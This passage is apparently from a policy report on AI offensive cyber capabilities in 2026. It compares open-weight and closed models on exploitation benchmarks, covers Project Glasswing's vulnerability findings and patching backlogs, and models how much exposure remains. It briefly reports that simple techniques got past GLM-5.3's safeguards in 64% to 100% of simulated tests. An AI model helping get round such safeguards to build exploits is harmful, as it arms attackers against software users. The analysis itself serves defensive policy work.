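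The small models were weaker at exploitation. The FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker room for only about 304 bytes and the full attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the other models proposed this when Fort described the problem to them, although several suggested alternatives that looked plausible. Fort did not run any of these alternatives, and the models had no tools to test them. His results fit Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview was further ahead in exploitation than in finding flaws.

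### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results a week later in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. A model gets a description of each vulnerability and earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

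Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest models. It completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

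UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In its tests, Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but it produced no verified solutions on the hardest set of challenges.

Kimi K3 also shows that a model's general lag is a poor guide to its cyber lag. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on general ability. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview was often achieving it by early April, 100 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

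Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December AISI compared it with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Moonshot published the weights almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which fits the July range.

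Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that network, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra already had. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

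The comparison seems fair in most respects. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same tools and that AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The small network had antivirus software on every machine. But ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. A model that succeeds half the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten attempts. On the hardest network, the models are comparable only in that both failed. Martin reports that there were still no human defenders.

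Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag, based on Epoch AI's cyber index. The best open-weight model on that index was Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 32-step network attack | None given (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | At least 7 months |
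| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new networks | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general ability | Fable 5.1 | About 2 months |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka, general ability | Fable 5 | Almost 6 months |

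### What lengthens or shortens the lag

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag depends partly on their supply of computing power and on how much they can learn from American models through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also strengthened their blocks on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures are delaying Z.AI's next main model, GLM-5.5.

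Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer intervals would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If only one company published strong models, and each was two months behind on release, the lag would grow to eight months before the next model arrived and average five with six-month intervals, or grow to 14 and average eight with 12-month intervals. In practice, other companies would fill some of the gaps. For example, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, though the model was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

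Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which would return the lag to roughly where AISI found it in 2025. Nobody has yet measured such a gap since the new rule.

The lag would shorten if the leaders slowed down and their rivals did not, but its current length does not show how quickly the rivals would catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, researchers and data from those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training material and espionage. If American developers paused, Chinese companies could continue their own research but would soon have nothing new to copy. A rival that stays five months behind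 mainly by copying might therefore need much longer than five months to overtake a leader that had stopped.

### A date for matching Mythos Preview

By the estimates available in July 2026, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If open models followed the same trend at that distance, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval widens this rough forecast to between November 2026 and December 2027.

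For attacks on networks, a rival seems to have caught up at the early end of the range. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and Mythos 5 is somewhat better than Mythos Preview at long attacks. On one benchmark of such attacks that Epoch AI cites, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks and Mythos Preview 29.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had therefore probably caught up with Mythos Preview at this kind of work by 4 November 2026, just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is an inference from a few attempts, since AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview.

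Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview in seven months, which is about the usual speed, even though few of them could have had access to it. This is partial evidence that restricting the model did not hold them back. But Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was open to the public from 9 June except during the shutdown. American agencies accuse Moonshot of having distilled it for the Kimi K3 family, so Moonshot may not have caught up on its own.

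There is no good date yet for when open models match Mythos Preview at exploitation, the skill in which it was furthest ahead. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution in July, but open models have improved since. A report of 29 October, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This does not establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because the fix shows the model where the flaw is and Firefox is a different target from the one in ExploitBench. Running the newest open models on the same 41 Chrome flaws would be a much better test.

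Nobody can properly measure how far rivals lag in finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Open models may have matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws long ago, as AISLE believes, or they may still raise too many false alarms to be as useful.

The models available in December 2026 are even stronger. Martin quotes an assessment in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's best closed models to appear in open-weight models in 2027.

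## What defenders can do before rivals catch up

If open-weight models match the best closed ones within four to seven months, a restriction preserves defenders' lead for only that long. That lead can still be valuable because the repairs made during it remain after it ends. An attacker who gets an equally capable model in November cannot use a flaw against customers who installed the fix in July. The value of the lead therefore depends on how many flaws defenders find and repair in time, and on whether attackers would have found the same ones.

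### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), called this period an "adaptation buffer". Training the best model costs more each year, but reproducing any particular ability quickly gets cheaper. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep that ability from every criminal would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. Toner thinks it should instead use the limited time when it knows what attackers will soon be able to do to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), had already argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that societies should also adapt.

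Toner agrees with the incremental-risk view that a restriction cannot keep a capability from attackers for good, but she supports limited efforts to delay its spread because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. Her suggestions include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She warns that the buffer might be too short, or that a new technique might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking.

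### Who had access to Mythos

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a buffer. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview, with twelve large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations. The project later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), noted that the early participants were mostly information technology companies. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make equipment that controls power grids, water plants and factories, appeared to be missing. Anthropic had given $4 million to open-source security organisations, but it had not published a full list of participants, so IAPS could not tell how much help reached open-source maintainers. Independent researchers were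 unlikely to fill the gap, because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6 and many open-source projects pay little or nothing for a bug report.

Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 on 21 August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Business customers could have the model scan their own code and would receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They could not instruct the model directly, so they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals to form three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

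These customers got little or no head start. By early September anyone could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers considered comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over attackers with similar models, but that "those models have now arrived".

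### What Glasswing found

In the first month, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

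Outsiders could not check most of these figures, because the partners were withholding details until users had installed the fixes. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and found it strange that so few of the flaws had been patched. Software makers' updates are better evidence that more flaws are being fixed. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI for the surge, while Oracle fixed 1,449, up from 309 in July 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). But these companies could use several AI models, so the increase cannot all be attributed to Mythos.

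*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws from its own scan of open-source software Anthropic had reported by 22 May, and how many of those flaws maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic (2026) gave newer figures on 2 November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
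| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Between those dates, Anthropic's models produced roughly 28 new candidate flaws for every flaw maintainers patched.

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate vulnerabilities and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. That rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical.

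Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, returned to the subject in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed, while the company's dashboard listed 629. The ledger probably understates the repairs, since Garrity had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. He also reported that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged the other nine. The rejection rate may be lower for programs less thoroughly checked than curl. Even when a security firm confirms that a bug is real, fixing it may not stop an attacker.

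### From a finding to an installed repair

Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw. An outside firm first has to reproduce it, judge its severity and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidate flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws to maintainers. Up to about 4,100 were still waiting, though some of those may have been duplicates or already known. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

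The maintainer then has to write a patch. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that used Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they didn't have to rely on volunteers or go through the disclosure process. If so, a better model will not remove much of the delay unless it also takes over some of the checking and repair.

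In October, Anthropic tried to shorten the queue by offering projects free scans and immediate reports that no person had reviewed (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). However, it built the service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, according to its *OSS Scanner* page (2026). The projects that most need help would therefore have to wait or find it elsewhere.

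By custom, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits about 90 days before publishing the details. In November, Anthropic decided to shorten its wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting on 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It will still give more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw secretly, but if an overworked volunteer maintainer misses it, attackers may learn about the flaw before a fix exists. Some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpublished after the old 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

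A published patch protects only the people who install it. Hospitals and utilities often cannot switch systems off for an update. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that use industrial control systems. Only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about downtime. Some old equipment will never get a patch because its maker no longer supports it.

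Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it repairs. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures may exaggerate the change. If they group flaws by disclosure date, the recent averages include only flaws that were exploited quickly. But even if the true average is several weeks, an organisation that installs patches every quarter is exposed for much of the time between updates.

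Organisations that cannot patch quickly can take other precautions. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, more than one proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help people notice an intrusion. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urged every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, and asked Congress to fund work on open-source software, small businesses and local utilities.

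### How much exposure remains

Suppose that attackers with a Mythos-class model could exploit certain flaws in a set of systems, but defenders get the model first and repair 20% of the systems still exposed each month. After L months, 0.8^L of the original exposure is left, which is 41% after four months and 21% after seven.

If defenders find only half the flaws that attackers would find, the other half stays open however fast people install patches. The remaining exposure is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^L.

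| Months of lead | Exposure left if defenders find every flaw | Exposure left if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 41% | 70% |
| 7 | 21% | 60% |
| 12 | 7% | 53% |

If defenders find half the flaws, the first month removes 10 percentage points of exposure, but the eighth removes only about two. Each extra month of restriction therefore achieves less than the one before, unless defenders also find more of the right flaws. If they found 80% of them, 37% of the exposure would remain after seven months. If they still found only half but doubled the repair rate to 40% a month, 51% would remain.

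Delays in producing patches also reduce how much defenders can fix. If checking, reporting and writing the patches took the first three months of a seven-month lead, defenders would have only four months to install them, and 70% of the exposure would remain at the end. Some industrial sites would do worse. If each month they repaired 5% of the systems still exposed, 70% would remain exposed after seven months, even if defenders had found every flaw.

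The example is optimistic in some ways. Well-run organisations tend to patch first, so the monthly patching rate would probably fall as only the slower ones remained. New software also brings new flaws. CSIS reports that some experts warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it writes.

### Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

In the example, defenders' repairs remove more of the attackers' opportunities when both sides find many of the same flaws. A high overlap also makes an unrepaired flaw more dangerous, because someone else has probably found it already.

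When people did most of the searching for software flaws, researchers thought that different searchers found fairly few of the same ones. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of the flaws they used within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports from widely used software and put the figure at 15 to 20%. The estimates differ partly because the owners of a secret collection choose flaws that are hard to find, while bug reports include many easier ones.

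AI seems to have made it more common for separate groups to find the same flaw. In late April 2026, Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. He was supporting another engineer's advice to treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. At Samba, an open-source program for sharing files across a network, perhaps a third of the valid security bugs were reported more than once, according to Douglas Bagnall in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Anthropic said it shortened the disclosure deadline mainly because rediscovery was becoming more common.

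VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The ledger also marks more than 1,600 entries as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of its own findings. Garrity later cited these entries as a sign that other people were finding flaws first, but under that definition they are not evidence of rediscovery by others.

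This evidence does not give a figure to replace the 50% in the example. Bagnall's estimate of a third is a rough impression from one project and has no time limit, so it is hard to compare with the 2017 estimates. The reports also come mostly from people trying to help, who may use the same few models in similar ways, while a capable attacker may use a different model and concentrate on one target. The overlap between defenders and attackers could therefore be lower than the overlap among defenders.

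Even if the overlap is higher, there is still a reason to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, which is an argument for coordinating fixes so that everyone affected can release them together.

### What the June shutdown cost defenders

The Commerce Department's order took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, and for longer if they were not on the list that Lutnick approved on 26 June. Anthropic did not update its public ledger between 22 May and late summer, so outsiders cannot use it to see whether repairs slowed.

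The shutdown probably did little harm to open-source projects. In May Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report, so reviewers and maintainers had plenty to do without new findings. The shutdown probably did more harm to companies that could use the model to repair their own code quickly. Defenders who wanted to use Fable 5 for security monitoring, as Stamos had suggested, could not do so for 18 days.

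Even if all repair work in the invented example had stopped for 18 days, about 62% of the exposure would have remained after seven months instead of 60%. The loss would have been greater if the pause had delayed the repair of an especially dangerous flaw, or if defenders had stopped relying on American models.

### Whether attackers got there first

By late 2026 there was little public evidence that attackers had made much use of flaws found by AI. Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities (CyberScoop). By November he had traced 442 flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let an outsider read a site's database without logging in. Attackers may have found that flaw themselves or learned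 about it from the published fix.

Garrity takes these low rates as a sign that people have exaggerated the danger. But successful repairs would also produce low rates, because a flaw that defenders find and repair early should be less useful to attackers. The count leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that attackers have kept to themselves. It also provides little evidence about Mythos-class models in criminal hands, because it covers the first half of 2026, before anyone could download one.

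GLM-5.3 provided a better test once Z.AI published its weights. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, so open models may have nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploitation within about five months. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Yet by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This is only weak evidence that the danger was small, because a month is not long for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to identify the model used.

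Attackers could also do serious damage without a Mythos-class model or a new flaw. IAPS reports that in early 2026 a single attacker used AI to help break into nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. IAPS expects automated attackers to concentrate on known flaws and badly configured systems, which defenders could have started fixing long before Anthropic announced Mythos.

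## What remains of a lead after rivals reach the same capability

By the time Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, OpenAI's newest models had broken into a harder network that neither Kimi nor Mythos could breach. American developers were still ahead, but anyone could now download a model that attacked networks about as well as Mythos 5.

A "lead" can mean either sole possession of a capability or a relative lead over rivals. A developer has sole possession until a rival's model can do the same thing. It has a relative lead while its best model is better than any rival's, and it can keep that lead for years by gaining new capabilities as fast as the old ones spread. Keeping a capability away from attackers requires sole possession, while a relative lead is useful only if better models can protect people from worse ones.

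Leading models can remain more reliable at an attack after a rival first completes it. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in July 2026, after four publicly released closed models had done so. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that completing it was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", although the best closed models still succeeded far more often than Kimi K3.

### Why capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

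Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both things can happen at once. In their model, a developer's spending determines how well its AI performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a dollar buys more computing operations, and the same number of operations yields better performance, such as higher accuracy on a test. This has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year. The performance effect helps every developer, so the one with the most money can stay ahead.

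Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 21 months, and one with a hundredth would take about 42 months. By then the leader would have used the same savings to train something better. Open-weight developers have matched closed cyber models much sooner, perhaps because their budgets are larger than a tenth of the leader's or because they learn from the answers of the leader's models.

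In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax these assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people get the capability without paying to train the model.

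A lead also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost no accuracy and smaller developers can catch up completely. Many cyber tasks probably have a ceiling too. Once a model can reliably break into a badly maintained network, a better model can do little more than finish sooner. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that even a model that is better in every way may bring no benefit if an inferior one is good enough.

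### A six-month lag in numbers

AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Both figures come from tests that limit a model to 2.5 million tokens per task.

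If the leader and its rival both improve at this rate and the rival stays L months behind, the leader can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as its rival can. For a six-month lag, that is about 2.4 times. Suppose the leader can now complete two-hour tasks, which is roughly AISI's estimate for the best models under this token limit.

| Months from now | Longest task for the leader | Longest task for a rival six months behind |
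|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 6 | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 12 | 11.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 18 | 28.4 hours | 11.7 hours |

The leader's model can always complete tasks 2.4 times as long as the rival's can, and the gap grows from about 1 hour to nearly 17. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour tasks. The leader's model reaches that level after 9.4 months and the rival's after 15.4. However far ahead the leader is by then, the rival's model is as dangerous as the leader's was six months earlier.

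The 2.4 figure is rough. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, and AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months, which would put the leader 2.1 times ahead. AISI later found that the trend for recent models was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, it would be 2.9 months and the leader would be about four times ahead. Under any of these estimates, defenders would still have at most six months before the rival caught up.

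### When a better model protects defenders

A relative lead protects people only if defenders can use the better model to stop attacks made with the worse one. A model that completes tasks 2.4 times as long therefore does not make anyone 2.4 times safer. The protection depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain from better tools.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied a similar problem in 2019, asking how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. According to Pilz and colleagues, Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. For software flaws, their model favours attackers at first, then defenders as investment grows.

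Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers find ten, defenders have repaired one of those, and nine remain usable. If each side finds half, 25 remain usable. If each side finds 90%, the number falls back to nine, because defenders miss only ten flaws.

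This result depends on everyone installing the patches. If only half the systems are patched, attackers can still use every flaw they have found against the other half.

| Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders find | Usable flaws if every system installs repairs | Average usable flaws per system if half install repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
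| 50% | 90% | 5 | 27.5 |

When only half the systems install repairs, the average system keeps getting less safe as models improve on both sides, and the later stage that favours defenders never arrives. In the last row, where defenders have a relative lead, there are 80% fewer usable flaws than in the second row if all systems install the repairs, but only about 27% fewer if half do.

An old flaw is a worse case for defenders. If attackers already know about it and the software's maker released a patch last year, the systems at risk are those without the patch, and a better model for finding flaws doesn't change how many there are.

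The actual pattern in 2026 looks a little like the early part of this example. In September Schneier (2026) called the record number of patches a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expected the number of flaws found to keep rising and then fall as the models ran out of flaws to find, but did not know how high it would go or when it would start to fall. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin, who worked on Epoch AI's study of Mythos, also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run at finding flaws, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches spread slowly. But Chauvin thinks the ability to write exploits mostly favours attackers, which is less encouraging for defenders because exploitation was the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

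Software flaws are already being found faster than they can be repaired. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. In one week in November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. A better model could help write and test patches, but an organisation still has to decide when it can risk changing a system that people depend on.

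Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Defenders can design and monitor their own networks and recover after an attack, and an attacker has to get through every layer of defence. Attackers can choose the target and the time and need only one success, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running reliably. Lohn concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side is favoured.

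Several of the defenders' advantages depend on control over their systems, which partly explains where a better model would help most. A software maker can run the model on new code before anyone else sees the code. A cloud company can repair a service once for all its customers. Engineers can also use AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it meets certain security requirements. Lohn points out that even a superintelligent attacker couldn't break such software directly, although it could attack the hardware or another assumption behind the proof. A water plant with 20-year-old equipment has none of these options, and its operators would gain little from a model that finds more flaws they can't repair.

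### Criminals and states

The leader's advantage in resources is greatest against individuals and small criminal groups. Pilz and colleagues write that authoritarian states and large companies could train models much closer to the best, so a defensive model would have a smaller lead over theirs.

Criminals can often avoid the best-defended targets, because someone who wants a ransom does not need to break into a particular bank. If 95% of 1,000 companies have repaired a known flaw, the other 50 are still vulnerable, and an old model may be good enough to find and attack them. A bank with the newest model may therefore be much safer while the total number of successful crimes hardly falls. The relative lead helps most for people who would otherwise be easy targets, but only if somebody gets the better tools to them.

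A state that wants the plans of one aircraft or the files of one ministry cannot switch to another target. Its targets tend to be large organisations with skilled defenders, who are more likely to have the best models and the people to use them. These defenders can use a relative lead more easily, but the state can keep trying for years, steal a better model, or build tools for the purpose. Lohn suggests that governments could stay ahead in offensive cyber operations with classified data and tools, even if they did not lead in AI generally. A comparison of public models could miss this advantage.

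State hackers also seem willing to use models that are well behind the best. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology describes two cases from Taiwan in *Dark models* (2026). The Taiwanese company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after delegating reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The Israeli company Dream described a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government in July. The attackers used up to eight AI agents over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not tell which model they had used.

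Both accounts come from security companies, and twice as many attacks may not mean twice as many successes. Still, if the groups could do this with DeepSeek, an American lead in AI did not prevent it. Lee adds that companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products, so the attacks are also harder to trace. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier writes that he and others already see governments and criminals attacking with AI. He expects monitoring by AI companies to matter less as more people run powerful models on their own machines.

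### Computing power after the weights have spread

A person who downloads a model's weights still needs computers to run it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made this argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He guessed that Mythos Preview had about eight trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for the largest open-weight models of the time. Running a model that size might take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these figures were rough estimates. Far fewer people could afford this than could download the weights, so Lambert thought such a model would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

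Lambert is right that the weights alone are not enough, but $10,000 a day pays for a system that can serve many users, which is more than one attacker needs. When Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into AISI's simulated networks, each success cost about $42, so $10,000 would pay for about 240 successful attacks. An attacker has to pay for the whole system only if they want complete privacy. If they accept some risk, they can rent a share of it from a provider that does little to vet its customers.

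Open-weight models have also grown. Kimi K3, which came out three months after Lambert's article, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Its size makes it harder to run at home, but it also means that a model may be dangerous without being as large as Lambert guessed Mythos is. The computing power a dollar buys also doubles about every two years, according to an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, better hardware alone would cut a cost of $10,000 a day to $5,000 in two years, and more efficient models would cut it further.

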